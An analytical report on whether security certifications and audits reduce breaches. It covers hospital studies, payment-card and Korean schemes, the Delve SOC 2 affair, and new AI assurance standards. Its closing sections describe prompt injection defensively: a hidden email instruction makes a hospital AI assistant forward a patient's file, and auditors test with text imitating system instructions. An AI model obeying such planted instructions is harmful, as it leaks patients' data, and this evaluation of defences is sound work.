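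If a factory has 100 unguarded machines that each injure someone once every ten years, putting effective guards on 90 of them would cut injuries from ten a year to one. But if a company fixes 90 of 100 security weaknesses, a determined intruder can still get in through the other ten. Attackers can also change their methods after a company improves its defences, so the benefit of a security fix may fade, unlike that of a machine guard.

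Some breaches are more like injuries because they can happen without anyone trying to defeat the company's controls, as when staff lose laptops or send records to the wrong person. Breaches by criminals who scan the whole internet for one known flaw fall in between, because these criminals often move on if a company has fixed it. The 20% reduction is therefore most relevant to accidental breaches and least relevant to breaches by skilled attackers who have chosen a particular company.

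### Hospitals that were paid to attest

A study of American hospitals separated accidental breaches from attacks. The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and put them to "meaningful use", a set of requirements that included some security measures. Hospitals claimed the money by attesting that they met the requirements. The security part of a later version, set out in the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services' *Eligible Hospitals, Critical Access Hospitals and Dual-Eligible Hospitals* (2016), required a hospital to answer yes to a statement that it had conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed necessary updates and corrected the deficiencies it found.

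*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) studied hospitals that attested to the first stage of the programme. It used matching and difference-in-differences, as the American injury study did.

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link found | No link found |

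Accidental breaches probably rose at first because staff at attesting hospitals were often learning to use new record systems. The hospitals may also have become better at noticing mistakes. Researchers who ended their study after a year could have concluded that the programme increased accidental breaches.

The results are weak evidence that certification does more lasting good against accidents than against attackers. External breaches fell with no further improvement, which could mean that the benefit stayed the same or that it faded. The programme also changed how hospitals kept records, so the study can't show what the security requirements achieved on their own. Hospitals could also have answered yes whether they had fixed their risks or only written them down.

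An earlier study suggests that compliance adds little at hospitals that already manage security well. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and breaches affect each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced the hospitals' perceived compliance, but compliance had no effect on breaches. This resembles Toftegaard's result for Norwegian grid operators, where certification seemed to help small companies but not large ones.

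### Investing before or after a breach

Security spending may also work better when a hospital invests before a breach. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared hospitals that invested beforehand with hospitals that invested in response to a failure. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013).

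The study used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the failure rate. In a version that measured investment by estimated cost, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower failure rate. Reactive investment made practically no difference.

The difference in results between proactive and reactive investment may be due to chance. The coefficient is −0.041 for proactive investment (standard error 0.017) and 0.002 for reactive investment (standard error 0.018). If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hospitals that invest after a breach have also already proved vulnerable or attractive to attackers, so their spending could reduce their risk and still leave them with as many breaches as other hospitals.

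The study also found that proactive investment was less effective under a legal mandate. The coefficients imply that each unit of investment was associated with a 1% lower failure rate where a mandate applied and a 4% lower rate elsewhere. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investment has more impact than involuntary investment.

Mandates may still be useful. In the same model, a mandate lowers the estimated failure rate by 79% at a hospital that had invested nothing. That figure is an extrapolation, and the states with mandates may differ in other ways. But a mandate could prevent many breaches by bringing every hospital up to a basic level, which would leave fewer breaches for additional spending to prevent.

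### Hospitals with security tools they may not use properly

A checklist can record that a hospital has bought encryption software without showing whether staff use it. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to measure the harm that results when security measures are adopted but not used. They distinguish "symbolic" adoption, which is mainly meant to satisfy outsiders, from "substantive" adoption, which makes a practice part of an organisation's daily work. They compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker but no alarm.

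The study followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882. It counted how many security technologies each one had, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. Across all the hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the association grew slightly stronger over time. Angst and colleagues tested whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches, but changing the order of the years made little difference. The association may instead arise because hospitals with more technology have more data to steal.

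The researchers had no record of which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they inferred it with a growth mixture model, which groups hospitals by how their breach risk changes over time. They called the group with steeply rising risk symbolic and the group with flatter risk substantive. By 2013, the estimated yearly chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group.

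That gap can't show that symbolic adoption causes breaches, because the model used breaches to form the groups. Only 2.1% of hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013, so if the model is right, the symbolic group can include no more than about 6% of hospitals.

Angst and colleagues support their labels by showing that theory predicted most of the characteristics of each group. For-profit, older and smaller hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, as expected, but teaching hospitals were less likely to be, contrary to expectation. None of these characteristics shows whether staff used the security technology properly. A small hospital might take security seriously and still have more breaches because it has fewer specialists.

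The study also concludes that symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective. The published coefficients don't clearly support this. They give the association between each additional technology and the odds of a breach in 2005, and the yearly change in that association, so adding eight years of change to the 2005 figure gives the association in 2013.

| Group | Odds of a breach per additional technology, 2005 | Implied for 2013 |
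|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 46% higher | 72% higher |
| Symbolic | 11% lower (not statistically significant) | 43% higher |

The association between additional technology and breaches worsened faster among symbolic adopters, but in 2013 additional technology was still associated with a larger increase in breaches among substantive adopters than among symbolic ones. The difference in how fast the association worsened could also be due to chance.

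Another weakness of the breach data is that when a health system had a breach, the researchers recorded one at every member hospital, reasoning that most systems share a patient index. They counted 515 breaches for 2005 to 2010, while Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with a breach in the same databases and years. The full total of 938 breaches therefore includes many repeat counts of the same event. The distinction between owning a control and using it well is still plausible, and insurers' data on partial use of security software support it, but the hospital study is weak evidence for it.

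### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. It is much more specific than SOC 2 or ISO 27001. It requires companies to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, install critical patches within a month and log who accesses card data. It also requires regular vulnerability scans and penetration tests, although small merchants can often complete a shorter questionnaire that omits some of these.

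Card companies, including Mastercard and American Express, founded the council that writes the standard in 2006. The council has no legal authority. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) explains that enforcement falls mainly to the acquiring bank, which processes a merchant's card payments. The council publishes no list of penalties, but industry sources put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Park and Hastings recommend an independent supervisor, because a bank that punishes a merchant may lose that merchant's business.

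Park and Hastings cite Verizon figures showing that the share of fully compliant organisations fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. They consider the 2023 drop temporary because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard.

These figures may sound worse than they are, because a company that misses even one requirement is not fully compliant. A company with an independent 99.5% chance of meeting each of 250 requirements would meet all of them only 29% of the time. The 32.4% figure could therefore describe companies that are nearly compliant or companies that ignore much of the standard, and the two groups would have very different risks.

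Park and Hastings argue that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance, comparing 32% for PCI DSS with 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and 87% for GDPR, the European data protection law. The comparison doesn't work. They had no compliance rates for the two laws, so they calculated a substitute from the number of penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations)

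A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100%. The multiplier is also arbitrary, and using 1,000 instead would raise the HIPAA score from 92% to about 99%. The 70% figure for NIS2, a European security directive, is the share of EU countries projected to have passed it into national law by the end of 2025, and doesn't measure whether companies comply.

The evidence on fraud is also limited. Park and Hastings cite two studies as showing that the standard reduces card fraud, but give no effect size. National fraud totals can't show whether it does, because chip cards and the growth of online shopping changed fraud over the same years. A criminal may also steal a card number from one shop and use it at another, so knowing where the fraud happened does little to identify whose security failed.

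However, banks can often trace the theft by looking for a shop where many of the stolen cards were used earlier. This can reveal a breach that the shop never noticed. Card companies and banks are therefore well placed to test the standard. They could take each merchant's compliance status at the start of a year and compare how many compliant and non-compliant merchants of similar size were breached that year.

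The industry has instead relied on a weaker argument. In 2009 Ellen Richey, then a senior risk executive at Visa, said that no company had been found compliant with the standard when it was breached. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor that had passed its assessment in 2008, had just disclosed one of the largest card breaches on record. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach.

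This reasoning is circular, because investigators judge compliance after they know about the breach. They examine the company much more closely than an ordinary assessor would, and they know from the breach where to look. In the invented example above, an equally close inspection of unbreached companies would find 71% of them non-compliant. The claim that no breached company was compliant would be informative only if investigators inspected similar unbreached companies in the same way, or if they used the compliance status recorded before the breach.

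### South Korea's certificates

South Korea requires large internet and telecoms companies to hold a security certificate called ISMS. They can meet the requirement with ISMS-P, which also covers personal data. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, oversees the scheme. Each certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks, like an ISO 27001 certificate.

Several certified companies had very large breaches in 2025. Hackers took SIM card data on about 23 million subscribers from SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. The company's ISMS-P certificate covered some of its customer systems but not the mobile network the data came from. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, fined the company about 135 billion won (roughly $97 million) and recommended that it extend the certificate to the network.

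Scope doesn't explain every case. Lotte Card, a credit card company, received its ISMS-P certificate on 12 August 2025. Two days later, hackers got in through a flaw that had been public since 2017 and took data on almost 3 million customers. In November the online retailer Coupang, which had held a certificate since 2021, disclosed a breach affecting about 34 million accounts. The suspect was a former employee who had kept a signing key that still worked, much like the departed engineer's forgotten access key described earlier.

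By late 2025, the regulator had counted 34 leaks of personal data at 27 companies with an ISMS-P certificate. These numbers can't show whether the certificate reduces the risk of leaks, because certified companies tend to be large and hold a lot of personal data.

South Korea's rules could allow a better comparison. One of the thresholds for compulsory certification is annual revenue of 10 billion won from online services. Companies just above it must certify and companies just below it usually need not, although the two groups may be very similar. Korean law requires both to report significant leaks. Comparing their leak records would remove much of the selection effect, though researchers would need many years of data because serious leaks are rare.

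In December 2025 the government announced plans to make ISMS-P compulsory for major holders of personal data, such as telecoms companies and large online platforms, and to set stricter criteria for them. Auditors would check the most important controls before starting the full audit and do more technical testing on site. The authorities would re-examine certified companies after a leak and could revoke their certificates if they found serious failings.

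More technical testing should help auditors find problems like Lotte Card's old flaw. Revocation gives companies a reason to maintain their controls between audits, but it could distort the evidence in the same way as Visa's list. If the authorities revoke the certificates of breached companies, the remaining holders will look safer even if the audits prevent nothing. To judge the reform, researchers will need to know which companies held a certificate on the day of each breach and what each certificate covered.

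## Why do audits pass organisations that are not secure?

Some auditors do their work properly and still pass an insecure company, because the weakness lies outside the audit's scope or the sample they checked. Others do too little work, or play down what they find, to keep a paying client. The best evidence that payment distorts audits comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India. In 2026, accusations against Delve, an American start-up, raised the question of whether something similar had happened with SOC 2 reports.

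### The client pays the auditor

A company that wants a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate chooses its own auditor and can choose another one next year. An auditor who reports many failures may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Dozens of software vendors now help companies collect evidence for a SOC 2 examination, and some also refer those companies to accounting firms, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a reason to please the vendor as well as the client. The journal's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that could threaten an auditor's independence. A vendor might sell the examination as part of a package and set the auditor's fee, impose a deadline, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. It might also insist on a "non-disparagement" clause,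 which could stop the auditor from telling a client about a problem. The article does not say how common these terms are.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers selected 473 plants and randomly chose about half to stay under the usual system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

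Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

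The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile among all plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Random assignment rules out selection effects, so this experiment is much stronger evidence than most research on security certificates. But the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from back-checking. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. A SOC 2 report goes to customers, and a more honest one would improve security only if customers acted on it.

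Back-checking would also be harder in security. An engineer can measure the same chimney twice, but a second accountant who repeats a SOC 2 test learns only whether the first one reported it correctly. The company could still have a weakness that neither tested for. The gap between 7% and 59% is also specific to Gujarat, so we can't infer from it how often accountants elsewhere misreport.

### The client sets the scope, and the auditor takes samples

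An honest auditor can miss a serious weakness because the client decides what the audit covers. SK Telecom's certificate, for example, did not cover the mobile network where hackers stole its subscribers' data. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to vendors' "SOC certification" badges because they imply that every company has passed the same examination.

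Auditors can also miss failures within the audit's scope because they check only a sample. If 200 people left a company last year and it failed to close 10 of their accounts, an auditor who checks 25 departures at random has about a one in four chance of missing all 10. If the company left only one account open, the chance of missing it is 87.5%. An auditor can reasonably conclude from a clean sample that the procedure usually works, even though an intruder needs only one open account.

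A larger sample would not solve the whole problem, because the auditor can only draw it from the company's records, which may not list something like the departed engineer's forgotten access key. The records also describe the past, so a customer who reads a report in December about a period that ended in June learns nothing about the six months in between.

Some auditors ask the client whether a control works and accept the answer without looking at records. Accountants warn in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that a rushed examination may rely too heavily on this method, called inquiry. An outside auditor who works this way adds little to a self-assessment.

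### Customers may not read the report

Customers could catch some of these problems by checking a report's scope and failed tests. Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argues in *The Delve Scandal* that customers should not treat a SOC 2 report as a formality. If customers only ask whether a vendor has a report, the vendor has no commercial reason to pay for a thorough one.

The evidence that few customers read the reports is anecdotal. The fullest account is *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the anonymous article that started the Delve affair, whose writer describes working for one of Delve's clients. *Delve* says that "quite a few enterprises" never looked at the client's report. Other buyers asked for the client's penetration test and latest risk assessment. The client could not produce a penetration test, and it lost several deals during buyers' security reviews. This is a single unverified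 account, but it suggests that careful buyers can recognise a weak report.

Even a careful reader would struggle to notice that an auditor had copied a report. Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to customers and other specified parties, so few buyers can compare several from the same auditor, and some may see only one. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are obvious templates to anyone who compares five of them.

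### The Delve affair

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, claiming that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver published a longer accusation in March 2026, with an analysis of the leaked files. The files included 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2.

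Delve confirms that the spreadsheet leaked but denies fraud. Its first public reply was *Response to Misleading Claims*. The table separates DeepDelver's allegations from what both sides accept.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | Accepted by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| The reports came from one template; 493 of the 494 drafts contain the same sentence about security software | Overlap is normal, because companies adopt standard controls and auditors supply templates | Delve used templates |
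| Drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had described their systems | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports | Delve gave clients draft reports |
| Delve gave clients fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | The documents were starting points for clients to edit | Delve supplied pre-written minutes and forms |
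| Auditors presented as American were overseas firms that approved reports without proper checks | Clients could choose their own auditor or an accredited firm from Delve's network | Delve referred clients to auditors |

The figure of 493 out of 494 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it refers to a single sentence, and two companies with the same software might reasonably describe it in the same words. DeepDelver reports similar counts for other sentences, but shared descriptions alone can't show that nobody tested the controls.

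The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 drafts state that the auditor could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. For example, every draft states that the company made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. Even if each company independently had a 99% chance of making no such change, the chance that all 259 made none would be only 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million. All 259 also cite the absence of cyber incidents as the reason for not testing whether the company had cyber insurance, although an auditor could have asked to see the policy.

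If DeepDelver's counts are right, someone probably wrote these results before examining the individual companies. The auditors may then have tested each company and corrected the draft, as Delve's account implies, or signed it unchanged, as DeepDelver alleges. An investigator could find out which by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' records of their tests.

The price DeepDelver describes also raises doubts. According to the article, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. At the $300 an hour that Schoenfeld assumed for audit work, $6,000 would pay for 20 hours. Software can reduce the work, and a small start-up needs far less of it than the large companies Schoenfeld studied, but it is hard to see how the fee could cover everything in the package.

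Delve changed its tone in its second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, published in early April. Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised to customers and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Kaushik did not admit fraud. He called the posts a smear campaign and said that, with help from cybersecurity firms, Delve had found signs that an attacker had bought its service under false pretences to steal internal data. Even if the drafts leaked that way, that doesn't show whether the auditors tested anything.

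Other organisations acted before the dispute was settled. The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the investor and training programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients moving to rival platforms. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, decided to repeat its certifications with another provider, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. None of these decisions is a finding by a court or regulator that Delve or its auditors committed fraud.

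The AICPA was worried about the market before DeepDelver's article appeared in March 2026. An earlier alert, described in Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*, warned that some vendors' websites listed auditors who did not appear to hold an accounting licence. The Journal of Accountancy's warning about "fast and easy" reports came out in February. In April, the AICPA published *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), which gives guidance on auditors' deals with vendors.

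The AICPA then changed its instructions for peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, should consider comparing several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of such reviews on 1 June. These checks could detect the kind of copying that DeepDelver alleges, whichever vendor is involved.

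### Weak certificates can attract the wrong companies

A company with something to hide may want a certificate more than an honest competitor does. If the certificate is easy to get, companies that hold one can be less trustworthy than companies without one, which economists call adverse selection.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found that 5.4% of websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Privacy seals are badges that websites display to reassure visitors, and TRUSTe was the best-known provider. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. The difference remained among complex commercial sites, so it did not arise just because simple sites have fewer ways to cause harm.

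An invented example shows how entry requirements produce this result. Of 1,000 websites, 900 are honest and 100 are dishonest. The honest sites need a seal less, so only 5% of them apply, compared with 15% of the dishonest ones.

| | Honest sites with a seal | Dishonest sites with a seal | Dishonest share of sites with a seal | Dishonest share of other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant passes | 45 | 15 | 25% | 9% |
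| Checks reject 80% of dishonest applicants | 45 | 3 | 6% | 10% |

With the same applicants, the seal is misleading in the first row and useful in the second. Edelman's data fit this pattern, because sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter provider, were slightly more trustworthy than average. TRUSTe's later checks were also poor. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe settled.

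Edelman's finding does not show that the seal made any website worse. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered more than the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still offer a harmful download. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of trustworthiness would have been misled.

Security certificates need not follow the same pattern. In the American and Danish studies of workplace safety, safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. A thorough audit also takes more work for a badly run company, because it has more to fix before it can pass. That extra work discourages the companies a certificate ought to exclude, but a vendor that promises a report with little work removes this deterrent. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's clients could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any compliance work. If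 so, an insecure company could publish the page with no more effort than a secure one.

### What keeps auditors honest

Accountants have a good deal to lose by signing a false report. Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 examiners must follow a code of ethics and professional standards. A firm that signs reports without doing the work should expect peer reviewers to find deficiencies, she says, and an unlicensed person who signs one breaks state law. She also maintains most accounting firms use the new tools properly.

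Peer review is compulsory in many places. New York originally exempted firms with fewer than three accountants, but changed its law in 2017 to cover every firm that provides attestation services, according to the New York State Education Department (2026). Buyers can look up a firm's peer review status in an AICPA database, as Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains. A large audit firm also has reason to protect its reputation, since it could lose hundreds of other clients in a scandal over one report.

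These penalties deter bad work only if someone is likely to discover it. Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, serious breaches are rare, and a breach does not prove that the audit was poor. Peer review should help, but the AICPA concedes in its new guidance that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. A reviewer who reads one copied report may find nothing wrong with it. Firms also usually choose and pay their own peer reviewers, which recreates part of the original problem. The AICPA's "enhanced oversight" programme, in which an expert re-examines some of the reviewers' work, comes closer to the back-checks in Gujarat.

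Even if every allegation against Delve is true, the affair can't show how common bad SOC 2 audits are, because the leaked files come from one vendor and weren't selected to represent the market. Warnings from established auditors are also limited evidence, since those firms compete with the cheap providers they criticise. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urges boards to question low-cost "SOC audit mills", but a low price alone doesn't show that an auditor skipped the work. The AICPA has an interest in defending a scheme it owns, and Pawlicki gives no figures to support her statement that most firms do the work properly.

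Published data could answer much of this question, but there is very little. The AICPA's 2026 guidance gives no rate at which SOC 2 examinations fail peer review. Accreditation bodies check the organisations that issue ISO 27001 certificates, but they don't appear to publish a failure rate for those audits either.

Audits of listed companies' accounts are much better documented. The PCAOB, the regulator whose inspections Liu studied, reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The Journal of Accountancy reports that such failures fell significantly in the 2025 inspections. The PCAOB chooses many of these audits because they look risky, so the true rate across all audits may be lower. Still, the figures show that licensed auditors under a public regulator often do inadequate work, and that outsiders can measure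 it.

The AICPA could produce a similar figure for SOC 2 by re-examining engagements chosen at random from all firms, including those with no warning signs. A sample of 300 would be enough. If reviewers found no engagements that broke professional standards, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. If they found 60, buyers would know that roughly one report in five was unreliable.

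## What do the new AI control standards ask for?

The new AI standards cover risks that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 were not written for, such as prompt injection and false statements by a model. AIUC-1, one of the new standards, also requires an outcome test in which testers attack the system at least every three months. But the standards largely leave companies and their auditors to decide how many attacks a system must resist.

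| Standard | Version | Contents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | A process for managing AI risks | A certification body |
| AI Controls Matrix | 1.1 (2026) | 247 control objectives in 18 areas | The company itself or an outside auditor |
| AIUC-1 | Launched 2025, revised in 2026 | More than 50 controls in six areas | The scheme's owner runs tests and an outside auditor reviews the evidence |
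| NIST control overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Existing security controls adapted to AI | Nobody issues a certificate |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 27001, but for AI. A vendor that sells AI-written notes to a hospital would have to identify the risk that a note contains the wrong dose, decide how much of that risk to accept, and show how it manages the risk. An auditor would check that the vendor follows this process, but the vendor would choose the acceptable error rate.

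The companion standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates (ISO, 2025). These rules add to the general ones that auditors already follow for ISO 27001, so a company can expect the same audit cycle.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance released its catalogue for AI in July 2025 with 243 control objectives (*AI Controls Matrix v1*, 2025). Version 1.1 has 247, according to an article by one of the Alliance's analysts (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The catalogue includes everything in the Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, so most of it is ordinary cloud security. The main addition is an area called Model Security, whose 13 controls address threats such as tampering with a model or stealing its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

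Companies can post their results in STAR for AI, a branch of the STAR registry. It keeps the registry's two levels, and Level 1 is a self-assessment of 320 questions.

The Alliance is also preparing an annex on catastrophic risks. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), pilot assessments are scheduled to begin in January 2027, and the first public registry entries are scheduled for the second half of that year. A STAR for AI entry from 2026 is therefore not evidence that anyone has assessed a company against the annex.

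### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. The article *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* lists the standard's six areas as safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

AIUC leaves general computer security to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Bregkou compares the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1 with the 247 controls in the Alliance's matrix. AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of them and partly covers 73. Of the 104 it does not cover, 97 concern subjects that AIUC deliberately left out, such as the physical security of buildings. AIUC-1 fully or partly covers 143 of the remaining 150 controls.

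By the same method, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls and misses five. These comparisons show whether two documents deal with the same subjects, but not whether auditors demand equally good evidence. A general requirement to manage a risk could count as coverage just as a detailed test would.

Fin, which sells a customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that certification takes roughly four to ten weeks and applies to a specific AI system or product. According to Schellman, an accredited audit firm, AIUC's own staff help a company fix any gaps and then run technical tests, including tests for prompt injection, data leaks and harmful outputs. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

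According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, the other firms that can do the audit are Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

This arrangement gives AIUC a conflict of interest. It wrote the standard, helps companies prepare, tests their systems and benefits commercially when more of them get certified. Schellman says it only assesses companies and gives no advice, which protects the final audit. But if AIUC chose easy attacks, an auditor who reviewed only the results might not notice.

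AIUC's interest in insurance, however, could give it a reason to keep its tests strict. When the company launched publicly with $15 million of investment, Fortune (2025) described its goal as building insurance, audit and certification for AI agents. A company that pays for its customers' accidents loses money if its tests are too easy. How much this helps depends on whether AIUC bears the losses itself or passes them to other insurers.

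### The joint certification with the accountants

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, which owns SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

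Combining the two schemes makes sense because each covers what the other lacks. For the hospital's vendor, a SOC 2 examination would cover things like departing employees' accounts, and the AIUC-1 tests would cover attacks on the assistant. Some of AIUC's accredited auditors, such as BDO and Grant Thornton, are accounting firms, so one firm could do both audits. If the partners keep AIUC-1's existing rules, AIUC will run the technical tests every three months.

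The joint certificate could still have SOC 2's weaknesses. A buyer who sees one certificate for "business risk" may not realise that the vendor excluded the company storing the recordings from its scope.

The certificate also doesn't necessarily come with insurance that would pay for a patient's or hospital's losses. A buyer would need to read the policy to see which losses it covers, its limit, and whether it pays the vendor or the vendor's customers.

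### NIST's control overlays

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. A control overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

So far, NIST has published detailed text only for predictive AI, which scores or classifies things. Its annotated outline, published in January (NIST, 2026), gives 11 example controls and lists 48 more that NIST might include. The outline uses two cases, predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. NIST planned a public draft by June 2026, but on 20 October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the outline. The page's title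 follows a September executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST hopes to finish the whole series in 2027.

NIST tells organisations that they may use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them, so the overlays will not work like a certificate. The outline also assumes that an organisation already has a full set of ordinary security controls, so a small AI company without one could not rely on the overlay alone.

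### How each standard treats prompt injection

A hidden sentence in an email might cause the hospital assistant described earlier to forward a patient's file. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor would have to identify this danger in its own risk assessment and choose a response. An auditor could accept the vendor's assessment, its plan and whatever tests it had designed.

The AI Controls Matrix is more specific. Control AIS-09 requires a company to "validate, filter, modify or block" harmful input according to its own policies. Control AIS-15 requires mechanisms that help the model distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the developer's system instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how to check this at companies that train models. The auditor interviews engineers, reads how they trained the model to make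 this distinction, and reviews the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The auditor should also try to make the distinction fail, for example by typing text that imitates system instructions.

A SOC 2 examination doesn't require such a test, so this is progress. However, most of the attacks the guide suggests use text that a user enters, whereas the hospital's attacker would hide the instruction in an email the assistant reads. AIS-15 should cover that case because the email is data, but an auditor who tried only the suggested attacks could miss it.

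AIUC-1 addresses the problem mainly through testing. *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, says the standard requires a programme to test resilience against hostile inputs and prompt injection. The January 2026 text, as reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, requires qualified third parties to carry out the tests. *Security*, an unofficial summary on aiuc1.pages.dev, also mentions monitoring for signs of injection and filtering inputs in real time.

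Bregkou notes that the mid-2026 version of AIUC-1 had no equivalent of AIS-15. This may matter less than it seems, because buyers care whether attacks succeed, and a good test would show whether they do, whichever mechanism the developer had chosen.

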